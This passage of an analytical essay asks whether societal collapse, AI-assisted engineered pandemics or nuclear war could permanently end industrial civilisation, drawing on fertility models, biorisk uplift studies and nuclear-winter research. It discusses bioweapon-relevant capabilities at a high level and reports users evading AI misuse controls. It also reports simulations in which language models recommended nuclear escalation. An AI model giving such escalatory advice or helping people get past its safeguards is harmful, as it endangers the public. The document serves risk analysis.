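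### Climate and coal

When Rodriguez released the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She also said she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

This matters because her estimates assume that farming returns within years. If the heat prevented farming for 300,000 years, humanity would have about a 29 per cent chance of going extinct from natural causes before farming returned, even at a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year. The warming would have that effect only if it made farming impractical nearly everywhere, because people could move if the good land only shifted towards the poles.

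A shortage of accessible coal could be a more lasting problem. Britain industrialised with abundant coal, and later generations have burned much of what was easiest to reach. MacAskill, in a chapter summarised by A Happier World, is optimistic about recovery even if 99 per cent of people die. But he warns that the remaining 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialise without accessible coal, and that it is disappearing quickly.

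Rodriguez replies that plenty of coal is left. A single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and comes from trees that grow back. They could generate electricity from wind and water. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, somewhat more than the 40,000 or so that supports an average European.

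The mine shows that large amounts of surface coal still exist, but its output depends on modern machinery. People with picks and carts would dig far less, and those on other continents would have to find their own deposits. Land would limit charcoal production, since trees would compete with crops for it. Metals are less of a worry because, as Jehn points out, earlier generations have already refined them, so survivors would only need to melt them again.

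Another of Rodriguez's readers argued that expensive fuel might prevent industrialisation rather than just delay it. In a farming society, extra food usually leads to extra people. If output grows by 0.2 per cent a year while the population can grow by 0.3 per cent, output per person falls until hunger or disease stops the population growing, and little is left to invest in machines. Economists call this the Malthusian trap. Britain escaped because its output grew faster than its population. A society with more expensive energy might make the same inventions and still grow too slowly to escape.

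Coal depletion could make a collapse permanent, because coal does not form again on any timescale that would help. Whether it would depends on how cheaply charcoal, wind, water and the remaining coal could power industry, and nobody has shown that they would be too expensive. Depletion would also have to prevent recovery in every region and every century, because one society that industrialised again could spread its methods to the rest, as Britain did.

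Haydn Belfield examined these questions in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In his summary, he says that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

### How many people progress needs

Recovery would require enough people to use the available fuel and farmland. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that technological progress depends on a large population, and that nothing guarantees the world will keep one. They consider falling birth rates without a catastrophe. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, and two-thirds of people now live in countries below that level. If the worldwide rate settled at 1.66, the American rate in 2020, yearly births would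 fall from about 140 million to under 10 million by 2445.

Geruso and Spears give three reasons why a small population would struggle. First, people in a large economy can specialise, and a world with far fewer people would have far fewer molecular biologists to design a new vaccine. Second, everyone can benefit from an idea once one person has had it, so a larger population gives each person more ideas to use. Third, some costs, such as that of deflecting an asteroid, are the same for 10 million people as for 10 billion. If both populations were equally rich per person, a 0.1 per cent tax on the larger one would raise twice as much as a 50 per cent tax on the smaller.

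*Depopulation and Longtermism*, the 2025 version of the chapter, adds that a world of a few hundred million people might lose its future for good even without a huge disaster. A collapse could reduce humanity to that number, or fewer, within a few years.

The argument gives good reason to think survivors would progress slowly at first, but weaker reason to think they would never rebuild. The world had only about 800 million people when Britain began to industrialise. Survivors would also be rebuilding machines that others had already invented, which takes fewer original ideas, though not necessarily fewer specialists. A few million people could probably build steam engines and simple generators long before they could make computer chips. To go further, they would need a larger population.

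Geruso and Spears see no force that would bring this about automatically. They looked at 27 countries where, among women born since 1950, the average number of children over a lifetime had fallen below 1.9. In none has it risen above 2 again. They also doubt that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will reverse the decline, because they are having fewer children too and many of their children leave.

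Simulations they cite suggest a group with consistently high fertility would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That is too slow to prevent a decline over the next 200 years, but fast compared with Rodriguez's longer estimates of recovery time. The 27 countries are also all modern societies, where contraception is common and children cost more than they earn, and both conditions could change after a collapse.

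### Whether the population would grow back

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, compare what three models of fertility predict after a sudden loss of people. They consider only population size, and count recovery as having failed if the population stays permanently below what it would have been without the loss.

If a pandemic killed half of humanity but left farms and factories intact, each surviving farmer would have twice as much land and each factory worker twice as many machines, so wages and average wealth would rise. Something similar seems to have happened in Europe after the Black Death. The models differ over how parents would respond to being richer.

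In the Malthusian model, natural resources such as land limit the population. After a collapse, each survivor has more land, so survivors grow richer and can afford more children. The population then grows until it reaches its limit again.

The social determinants model assumes that couples aim for the family size considered right in their culture, even if wages rise. Under this model, a population that loses half its members stays half the size it would otherwise have been, at least until the culture changes.

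Economists who study modern fertility mostly use the Barro-Becker model. It assumes that parents care about their own consumption, how many children they have and how well off those children will be.

*u*ₜ = *c*ₜ^σ + α × *n*ₜ^(1−ε) × *u*ₜ₊₁

Here *u*ₜ is the wellbeing of a parent in generation *t*, *c*ₜ is the parent's consumption, *n*ₜ is the number of children and *u*ₜ₊₁ is the wellbeing each child can expect. α sets how much parents value having children. The exponents σ and 1−ε are between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of consumption or extra child adds less to the parent's wellbeing than the one before.

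Children also take time, and Alexandrie and Eden assume that each one uses up 16 per cent of a parent's working time. When wages rise, parents can afford more children but lose more income by raising each one.

With standard values for the other quantities, the population partly recovers after a shock that kills fewer than about 13 per cent. After a larger shock, parents have so many fewer children that the final loss is proportionally greater than the initial one. A summary of the 2025 edition, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, gives the worst case as a shock of about 35 per cent, which leads to a final loss just under 2.4 times as large, or more than 80 per cent of the population. Alexandrie and Eden caution that this shows only that such amplification is possible.

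Suppose instead that a war kills half of humanity and also wrecks half of all machines and buildings. Each survivor then has as much capital as before. If output is proportional to the people and capital that produce it, wages don't change, and parents have no economic reason to change the size of their families. In the Barro-Becker and social determinants models, the population stays at half of what it would otherwise have been. In the Malthusian model it still grows back, because there is twice as much land per person. But Alexandrie explains that none of the three models predicts recovery if the disaster destroys natural resources in the same proportion as people and capital.

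Most economists regard the Malthusian model as irrelevant to modern societies, where birth rates fell as incomes rose. Alexandrie and Eden allow that it might apply again in the distant future, if evolution favours people who want large families or if AI-driven growth runs into limits on energy or land. A deep collapse could make it relevant much sooner, because survivors who farmed by hand would live in the kind of economy Malthus described. The two models that predict no recovery assume norms or labour markets that might not outlast the collapse.

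The population would therefore probably grow back after a deep collapse, so long as the land remained fertile. But it would grow only to the size that hand farming can feed, and expensive fuel might make that limit permanent. A milder disaster could instead leave industry intact but the population permanently smaller. If value is proportional to the number of lives, permanently halving the population would only just meet the lower of Greaves's two cut-offs for an existential catastrophe.

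### A defensible range for *q*

The chance that a collapsed civilisation never regains industry depends on *s*, the chance that some obstacle makes industry permanently impossible, and *x*, the chance that, without such an obstacle, natural extinction comes before industry returns.

*q* = 1 − (1 − *s*) × (1 − *x*)

Rodriguez's calculation puts *x* between 0.01 and 3 per cent and leaves *s* at zero. An *s* below about 1 per cent is hard to defend, because industry has arisen only once and nobody has tried to build it without the coal Britain had. Jehn's view could justify a much higher *s*. He thinks people would probably get back to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years if the collapse has not ruined the planet, but he calls anything beyond that quite uncertain. Someone who shares his doubts and expects severe warming might set *s* at 25 per cent and *x* at 3 per cent, which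 makes *q* about 27 per cent.

A range of 1 to 30 per cent is therefore defensible, although the values of *s* are judgements rather than measurements. A much higher figure would require evidence that every substitute for easily accessible coal would fall short, in every region, for as long as people survived. A collapse that left the climate stable and many farming communities intact belongs near the bottom of the range, and a return to foraging on a much hotter planet belongs near the top. The reader who raised the Malthusian trap guessed that such catastrophes would reduce humanity's long-term potential by about 10 per cent. That guess includes the harm from worse values in a rebuilt world, which the range leaves out.

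The range applies only once industry has failed everywhere, which most disasters would not cause. Suppose 5 per cent of pandemics that kill a billion people make industrial civilisation collapse worldwide, and 10 per cent of those collapses are permanent. Unrecoverable collapse would then add only half a percentage point to *q* for such a pandemic.

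## Whether an engineered pandemic could be unrecoverable

Disease can spread widely from where it is released, so even a small group could in principle do harm worldwide, which is why many warnings about AI misuse focus on biology. The argument that such an attack could be existential has three premises: present AI makes a deliberate pandemic more likely, an engineered disease could be far deadlier than any natural one, and humanity might never recover from it. All three would have to be true of the same pandemic. For example, evidence that AI helps people work with known diseases is relevant to how likely an attack is, but it doesn't show whether anyone would survive one.

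### Whether present AI makes an attack more likely

For years, the main reassurance about biological weapons was that making them takes practical skill as well as knowledge. Someone can read how to do an experiment and still not know why it failed. In spring 2025 SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness nonprofit, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test to measure this kind of troubleshooting. Richard Moulange, an AI policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, said in a January 2026 interview with Wiblin that virologists scored 22 per cent on questions in their own areas of expertise, teams of virologists scored about 40 per cent, and the best AI model of the time scored about 45 per cent.

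A high score on a written test doesn't show that a model can make an unskilled person competent in a laboratory. Many studies of novices also test them only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, gave 57 people with little background in biology written questions and coding tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, work in a laboratory for eight weeks.

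Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated the work of producing a virus. All could search the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who had the models had a lower opinion of them at the end of the trial than in its second week.

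With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with the models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, so the models probably helped a little. Even a 2.62-fold improvement, the top of the estimated range, would raise the completion rate for the core tasks only from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, and five in six novices would still fail.

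Those models are now well over a year old, and the companies' own tests suggest that later ones help more. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Anthropic found in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks by a factor of 2.53, enough for the company to adopt stricter safeguards. Moulange told Wiblin that the model before Opus 4 had given biologists with PhDs little help, but that biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 almost reached the level Anthropic had defined in advance as critical.

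*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of its later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the company's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Anthropic still considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". The two judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns what a model can do for someone who uses it freely, while the risk also depends on whether anyone tries, gets past the safeguards and succeeds in a laboratory.

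The companies design and grade these tests themselves, and a better plan on paper may not lead to a better result in the lab. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, describes exercises in which Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get their models to help with biological threats. The models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement.

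Moulange concludes that safety researchers have worried too much about novices. He and Wiblin picture the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. AI helps people in the middle most, such as a skilled biologist working alone or a small group, because a complete beginner fails even with good advice and a leading laboratory already knows what to do. Harder projects require more expertise before AI helps, and for the hardest, only a state programme is close enough to success for AI to make a difference.

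The best public evidence of misuse also involves trained scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases from countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The users hid their locations and sought help with research that could support biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses, and the other two involved venoms and toxins, which could not cause a pandemic because they do not spread from person to person.

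The amount of help varied. In one case, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher to its weakest models, which the company judged had given mainly clerical help. In another, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application for a user in about an hour. In a third, Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The company also checked a month of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

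Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the findings before their release, called them "chilling examples" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that Claude is making biological threats imminent. The cases do show that researchers with laboratories and government funding want these models enough to evade controls. American officials believe that Russia, Iran and North Korea are pursuing biological weapons, so AI help for state-backed scientists may matter more than help for amateurs.

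Sceptics point first to the rarity of biological attacks. The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people to PhD level in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, Transformer notes, yet its deadliest biological attack of modern times, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If lack of expertise were the main barrier to attacks, they should have become more common as expertise spread. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism.

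Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give skill to people who already have the motive. The worry is reasonable in principle, since the few people who want to commit mass murder are rarely trained biologists. But it depends on AI making unskilled people capable, and Hong and colleagues found little sign of that in the laboratory. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University points out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back.

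The evidence suggests that present AI makes a deliberate pandemic somewhat more likely. Existing models save skilled people time, and some of those people work for governments that may want weapons. Nobody has measured how much this raises the chance of an attack. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent, in line with a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts, and he expects the figure to rise. A steady 1.5 per cent a year would amount to 14 per cent over a decade. That would be alarming, but the estimate includes pandemics that humanity would certainly survive as well as much worse ones.

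### Whether an engineered disease could be far deadlier

In *Here's how we're all going to die*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2026) imagines a pandemic that ends civilisation. In 2029, a heartbroken teenager asks an AI model without safeguards for viruses that would destroy the human race, and a careless laboratory makes them. The diseases spread silently for about two months before people start to die. Researchers design vaccines overnight, but by then most people are infected. About 5 per cent of humanity gets antiviral drugs in time and another 5 per cent is naturally resistant. Smith thinks these survivors would be too few to sustain civilisation, and in his scenario they end up living as people did in the Neolithic.

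Smith gives AI-enabled bioterrorism "about a 10% chance of bringing down civilization" and a 30% chance of causing world-changing destruction. He presents these as off-the-cuff figures. The teenager in his story uses a model far better than the best models of 2027, so the story is about AI that did not exist in December 2026.

*AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes at length from a reply by Claus Wilke, a computational biologist who has designed viruses. Wilke accepts that somebody may one day use an AI-designed biological agent to kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people, but he is confident that an attack killing millions is not worth worrying about for at least another few decades.

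Wilke's case rests partly on a trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads. Seasonal flu passes readily between people but kills few of them. The bird flu that most worries epidemiologists causes much more severe disease but has never spread efficiently among humans. Wilke says that nobody has done the basic science needed to combine the two properties. He says an AI model could not work it out without long and expensive experiments, and he compares the belief that it could to religion.

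Wilke also argues that the deadliest pandemic would come from a virus of only moderate lethality. COVID-19 killed millions, but it was mild enough that many people dismissed it, and people without symptoms could spread it. A much deadlier disease would frighten everyone into avoiding it. He therefore considers COVID-19 "near perfect as a pandemic supervirus" and doubts that a designed virus could do more damage.

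Past epidemics suggest that a pandemic could be much worse than COVID-19. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer. That epidemic and the Black Death killed a far larger share of the people they reached than COVID-19 did, and fear did not stop them from spreading through whole societies. Those societies had no vaccines and a poor understanding of infection, so a modern outbreak might go very differently. Still, nature has produced worse combinations of spread and lethality than the one Wilke calls nearly ideal.

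In his interview with Wiblin, Moulange makes a more general argument against the saying that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist. Engineers routinely make things that outperform anything in nature, such as stronger materials, and he sees no reason why disease should be an exception. Evolution usually changes a pathogen a little at a time and favours whatever helps it reproduce, which may not be what kills the most people, whereas a designer could make several changes at once and aim to kill.

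His best evidence comes from viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Researchers used an AI model trained on genomes to write entire genomes for new viruses of this kind, then made the viruses in a laboratory. The Spectator Australia reports that they made 16, in a study published in *Science*. Kovac reported on the work in August 2026 in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*. Some of the new viruses outperformed natural relatives, and Moulange says the most unusual differed by about 7 per cent from anything known in nature.

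This was the first time AI had designed a complete genome that was both new and functional, so it refutes the idea that AI can only copy what evolution has made. The result is much weaker evidence about human pandemics. The researchers could see which viruses worked by growing them with bacteria in a dish, but that kind of test can't show how a disease would spread through a city. A virus that infects people also has to overcome the human immune system and people's efforts to avoid infection.

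Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, takes a position between Smith's and Wilke's. Kaelber, who studies AI-assisted bioengineering and how natural viruses jump between species, says that AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. But he thinks the tools cannot invent new viruses from scratch, and that an attacker still needs materials and equipment that AI can't supply. He expects the near-term danger to resemble that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes.

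Kaelber also gives a figure that weakens Wilke's argument about the cost of experiments. One common task is designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025, so projects that once needed a large team may now need only a small one. But attachment is a single property that a laboratory can measure. Wilke's objection still holds for contagiousness and lethality in humans, which depend on many properties and which nobody can safely test together.

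A pandemic deadlier than COVID-19 is therefore plausible, and a skilled group using present AI might be able to cause one. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that present AI could help somebody make a disease that infects nearly everyone and kills nearly all of them. According to Transformer, experts doubted in early 2026 that even the most brilliant virologists could do this with the models of the time, although Manheim said he was unsure how far away that capability was.

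The combination is even less likely given Moulange and Wiblin's curve. Skilled individuals and small groups get the most help from AI in producing a known disease, but a disease worse than any in history would be a much harder project, perhaps possible only for a state. A government would have strong reasons not to release it, because its own citizens would catch it too. But it could still leak from a state laboratory by accident, and a leak would be just as deadly as an attack.

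### What would stand in the way of permanent loss

In Smith's scenario, a pandemic kills 90 per cent of humanity, but the roughly 820 million survivors would still have buildings, machines, farmland and libraries. Smith may be right that industry would collapse at first, since the survivors would be scattered and grieving, and too few of them could run a power station. But he gives no reason why their descendants could never rebuild it.

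If a collapse has a 1 to 30 per cent chance of being permanent, Smith's 10 per cent chance of losing civilisation becomes a 0.1 to 3 per cent chance of losing it permanently. A pandemic belongs near the bottom of that range because it leaves the climate and the soil unharmed. Someone who accepts the rest of Smith's argument could therefore put the existential risk at around 1 in 1,000, or a few times higher.

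Extinction would require much more. RAND could not rule out extinction from a pathogen but saw people's ability to isolate themselves as the main obstacle. In 1918 American Samoa kept the influenza pandemic out by closing itself to shipping, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population. Islands, remote valleys and polar research stations could do the same today with enough warning.

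The diseases Smith describes spread silently for two months so that nobody gets a warning. Well-connected cities would be infected before they knew to isolate themselves. To prevent isolation everywhere, a disease would have to reach every remote settlement before news of the first deaths spread, and places that receive a ship every few months would probably escape. People there would keep their families, leaders and skills, so they could contribute more to recovery than the same number of survivors scattered at random.

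Differences in immunity would protect others. People's immune systems vary with their genes and past infections, so even a very lethal disease tends to spare some of those it infects. If one person in 1,000 survived, about 8 million people would remain. If one in 100,000 survived, about 82,000 would remain, close to the level at which Rodriguez suspects extinction becomes more likely than not. These survivors would be thinly spread, and many would have lost everyone they knew, but some families might survive together because relatives share genes.

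People also change their behaviour when they are afraid. Wilke exaggerates when he suggests that fear would keep the toll of any deadlier disease below that of COVID-19, but his point becomes stronger as deaths mount. Survivors would avoid strangers, travel would stop, and each infected person would meet fewer others. A virus that lives only in humans dies out when it can no longer reach new people. One that also lived in animals could return for years, and small groups might then stay apart long enough to hinder rebuilding.

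Smith attacks medicine more directly than any other protection. He argues that a virus always has a head start because researchers begin work on a vaccine only when people fall ill. Even if AI could design one within hours, trucks and planes would still have to deliver it, and delivering the COVID-19 vaccines took months. This is a good reason not to trust AI to prevent a catastrophe, but it gives little support for the claim that a pandemic would cause extinction, because a vaccine that came too late for billions of people could still save the communities that the disease had not yet reached.

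Some defences could be ready in advance. Moulange recommends monitoring sewage for previously unseen genetic sequences, which could reveal a disease while it was still spreading unnoticed. Vaccines against whole families of viruses are in late-stage clinical trials, and he suggests giving them to soldiers and essential workers before any attack. Protecting the people who run power, water and food systems would make industrial collapse less likely, even if the disease killed a great many others. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* adds the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening makes a pandemic less likely to start but would not help survivors recover from one.

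These protections are not independent, because a long silent period would weaken isolation, caution and medicine at once. Multiplying their separate chances of failure would therefore underestimate the likelihood of extinction. However, natural resistance and the remoteness of rarely visited places do not depend on warning.

### Mirror-image life

Most of the molecules in organisms can exist in two versions that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life uses the same version of each main type, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite versions throughout. No such organism exists, but biologists have begun to treat the possibility as a separate danger.

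Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect or fight a mirror-image germ. Moulange told Wiblin that he considers this an extinction-level concern. Everyone might share the same weakness, in which case differences in immunity would not leave some people resistant. Isolation works against diseases that spread from person to person, but mirror-image bacteria that could live in soil and water might spread without human contact. If they also infected crops and animals, survivors would struggle to feed themselves.

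A mirror-image bacterium might not spread outside a laboratory, because it would be unable to digest many of the nutrients around it, just as our bodies would be unable to digest it. Nobody can test this without creating the bacterium. If it did become established across the world, though, it could keep harming survivors for generations. A high *q* requires a lasting mechanism like this, which an ordinary pandemic lacks.

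Moulange cites estimates that mirror-image life is at least ten years away, but adds that the geneticist George Church and other leading biologists worry that AI could make it possible sooner. Wiblin describes creating it as some of the hardest frontier science, and thinks only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to help meaningfully. Mirror-image life is therefore a reason to watch how AI changes biology over the coming decade, but a model from December 2026 could at most speed up part of a long research programme.

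### Ord's one in thirty

The best-known estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics is Toby Ord's. In *The Precipice*, he put it at 1 in 30 by 2100, more than 300 times his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. The estimates differ mainly because humans have survived natural disease for about 2,000 centuries, so a natural pandemic is unlikely to end the species in any particular century. That record does not provide comparable evidence of safety from diseases that people design.

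Ord gives several reasons to worry about engineered pandemics. Governments have run large secret weapons programmes, dangerous pathogens have repeatedly escaped from laboratories, and work that once needed the world's best scientists keeps getting cheaper and easier. He also warns against taking comfort from how few people biological attacks have killed so far. Most deaths from wars and terrorist attacks come from a few of the largest events, so a short record of small attacks is weak evidence of how bad the worst one could be.

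The philosopher David Thorstad disputes both of Ord's numbers in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*. He argues that Ord gives too little support for either, and he calls 1 in 30 "a very high number". The essay is part of a series in which he first gave a dozen general reasons for doubt and then examined the effective altruism movement's arguments for taking the risk seriously. He looked in particular at estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, many of which were orders of magnitude lower than those of the movement's leading figures. He found little credible support even for the lower numbers.

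Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Ord is estimating the danger of technologies that do not exist yet, for which there can't be much direct evidence, and he thinks it would be reckless to assume they are safe. Thorstad replies in effect that uncertainty alone does not justify a figure as high as 1 in 30. On permanence, Thorstad has the stronger argument. Weapons programmes, leaks and cheaper tools are reasons to expect a release, and Ord's point about unusually large attacks is a reason to expect that one could be very deadly, but none of these is a reason to expect that the survivors would fail to recover.

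A rough calculation shows how much the missing explanation would have to justify. If Moulange's 1 to 2 per cent a year held from 2027 until 2100, the world could expect about 0.7 to 1.5 AI-enabled pandemics. For the total existential risk to reach 1 in 30, about 2 to 5 per cent of them would have to be unrecoverable catastrophes. If that could happen only through the collapse of industry, and one collapse in ten was permanent, between a fifth and a half of these pandemics would have to destroy industrial civilisation everywhere. That is hard to believe of attacks with anything like present technology, since COVID-19 did not come close to that kind of destruction.

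Ord could reply that attacks will become more frequent and much more lethal as biotechnology improves, and that the danger may be concentrated in the last decades of the century. That would make his figure easier to defend but less relevant to present AI, because an estimate based on what laboratories will be able to do in 2080 does not measure how much damage someone could do with 2026 models.

### The weakest premise

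The claim that humanity would never recover is the weakest of the three. There is direct but limited evidence that AI helps skilled biologists, and some past diseases were far deadlier than COVID-19. We have no comparable evidence that a pandemic could prevent recovery, and even in Smith's scenario, hundreds of millions of people survive and still have most of the world's equipment. A pathogen that thrived without human hosts, or an attacker able to reach the most isolated communities, would make the claim much stronger. Present AI appears to provide neither, so its main effect on biological risk is to make terrible but recoverable pandemics more likely.

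## Whether nuclear war could be unrecoverable

Unlike a pandemic, a large nuclear war might dim the sun over the whole planet. Harvests could then fail even in countries that no missile reached, so distance would protect survivors less than it does against disease. Even so, RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. That finding does not settle whether the survivors would keep an industrial civilisation, or rebuild one if they lost it.

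### How AI could make a nuclear war more likely

Governments already own enough warheads for a global catastrophe, so AI could contribute to one just by influencing the people who control them. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke argue in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that using AI around nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons are. They worry that this use of AI adds new ways for equipment and operators to fail, and that it may change how secure rival states feel.

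An AI early-warning system might mistake a harmless rocket launch for an attack. Leaders would have less time to check such a warning if faster analysis led each side to expect the other to strike first. A convincing forged recording could also mislead a president who has sole authority to order a launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those commitments don't stop a model from shaping the assessments and options that the humans read.

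In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of them. No model ever gave in or withdrew, and when one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. One model was restrained when there was no time limit but escalated sharply when a deadline meant certain defeat. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because a random accident built into the simulation replaced a model's less extreme choice with the most extreme one.

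Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The states were fictional, the rules rewarded winning, and some prompts included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues got a very different result when they gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, each with a fixed list of answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

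The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues put the same question about escalation to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. They had no human answers for comparison, and a single multiple-choice question is a poor imitation of advice during a crisis. The two studies are good reasons to keep these models away from nuclear decisions, but neither shows how much using them would raise the chance of a real war.

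### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter is the cooling that might follow if nuclear weapons set many cities on fire. The heat of an explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which drives a column of hot air and soot upwards.

How long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere lies above the rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which warm the surrounding air and rise further, while winds spread them around the world.

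The soot then blocks sunlight, so the land cools, less water evaporates and less rain falls. In simulations of a very large war reported by the magazine Eos, the sunlight reaching the ground falls by about 75 per cent and rainfall by 58 per cent. Temperatures drop to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years. Crops ripen too slowly or die of cold, countries stop exporting food, and people starve once they have eaten the stored food.

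Forest fires provide some evidence that soot can rise this way. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 heated up in the sun, climbed high into the stratosphere and stayed there for many months. But it contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, far less than any of the amounts in studies of nuclear winter.

In 2022 a team led by climate scientists at Rutgers University estimated the famine that would follow six possible nuclear wars. Five are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is between Russia and the United States with its allies.

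| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads | Deaths from the explosions | People without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
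| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

If a nuclear war put 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the world's main crops would provide 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger fall than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farming regions would cool by up to 14.8°C, and crops would provide about 90 per cent fewer calories in the third and fourth years.

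The death tolls depend on how countries share food as well as on the cold. The table shows deaths if countries stop trading food, people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and each country gives as many people as possible just enough to live on and everyone else nothing. If countries instead shared all food equally, wasted none and fed all the animals' grain to people, even 47 million tonnes of soot, which leads to 2.5 billion deaths in the table, would leave enough for everybody.

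### How much soot would rise

For its famine estimates, the Rutgers team took soot quantities from earlier work rather than simulating burning cities, and assumed that all the soot reached the upper atmosphere. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption for the smallest war in the table. The researchers, at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the explosions and fires as well as the climate.

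The fires they simulated produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million in earlier studies. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter, and significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years.

Reisner and colleagues also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed 9 to 13 kilometres up, and got results similar to those of the earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree much more about fire than about how the climate responds to soot. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares their work, also traces the dispute to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack.

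Alan Robock, a leading nuclear winter researcher at Rutgers, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, and that it stopped too early. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases when clouds form, which would help lift the smoke. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues defended their wind speed and the simulation's length but agreed that the effect of clouds needs more research. They also accepted that their simulated fire was not a firestorm. They argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan, where most buildings are concrete.

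The reply includes new simulations with different amounts of fuel. In one, about 0.2 million of the 3.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. With far more fuel, about 1.5 million of 24 million tonnes did, which is again about 6 per cent. If fires in a war between the United States and Russia produced 150 million tonnes of soot and only 6 per cent of it rose that high, the stratosphere would receive 9 million tonnes. By the Rutgers estimates, several hundred million people would then go without food, instead of more than five billion.

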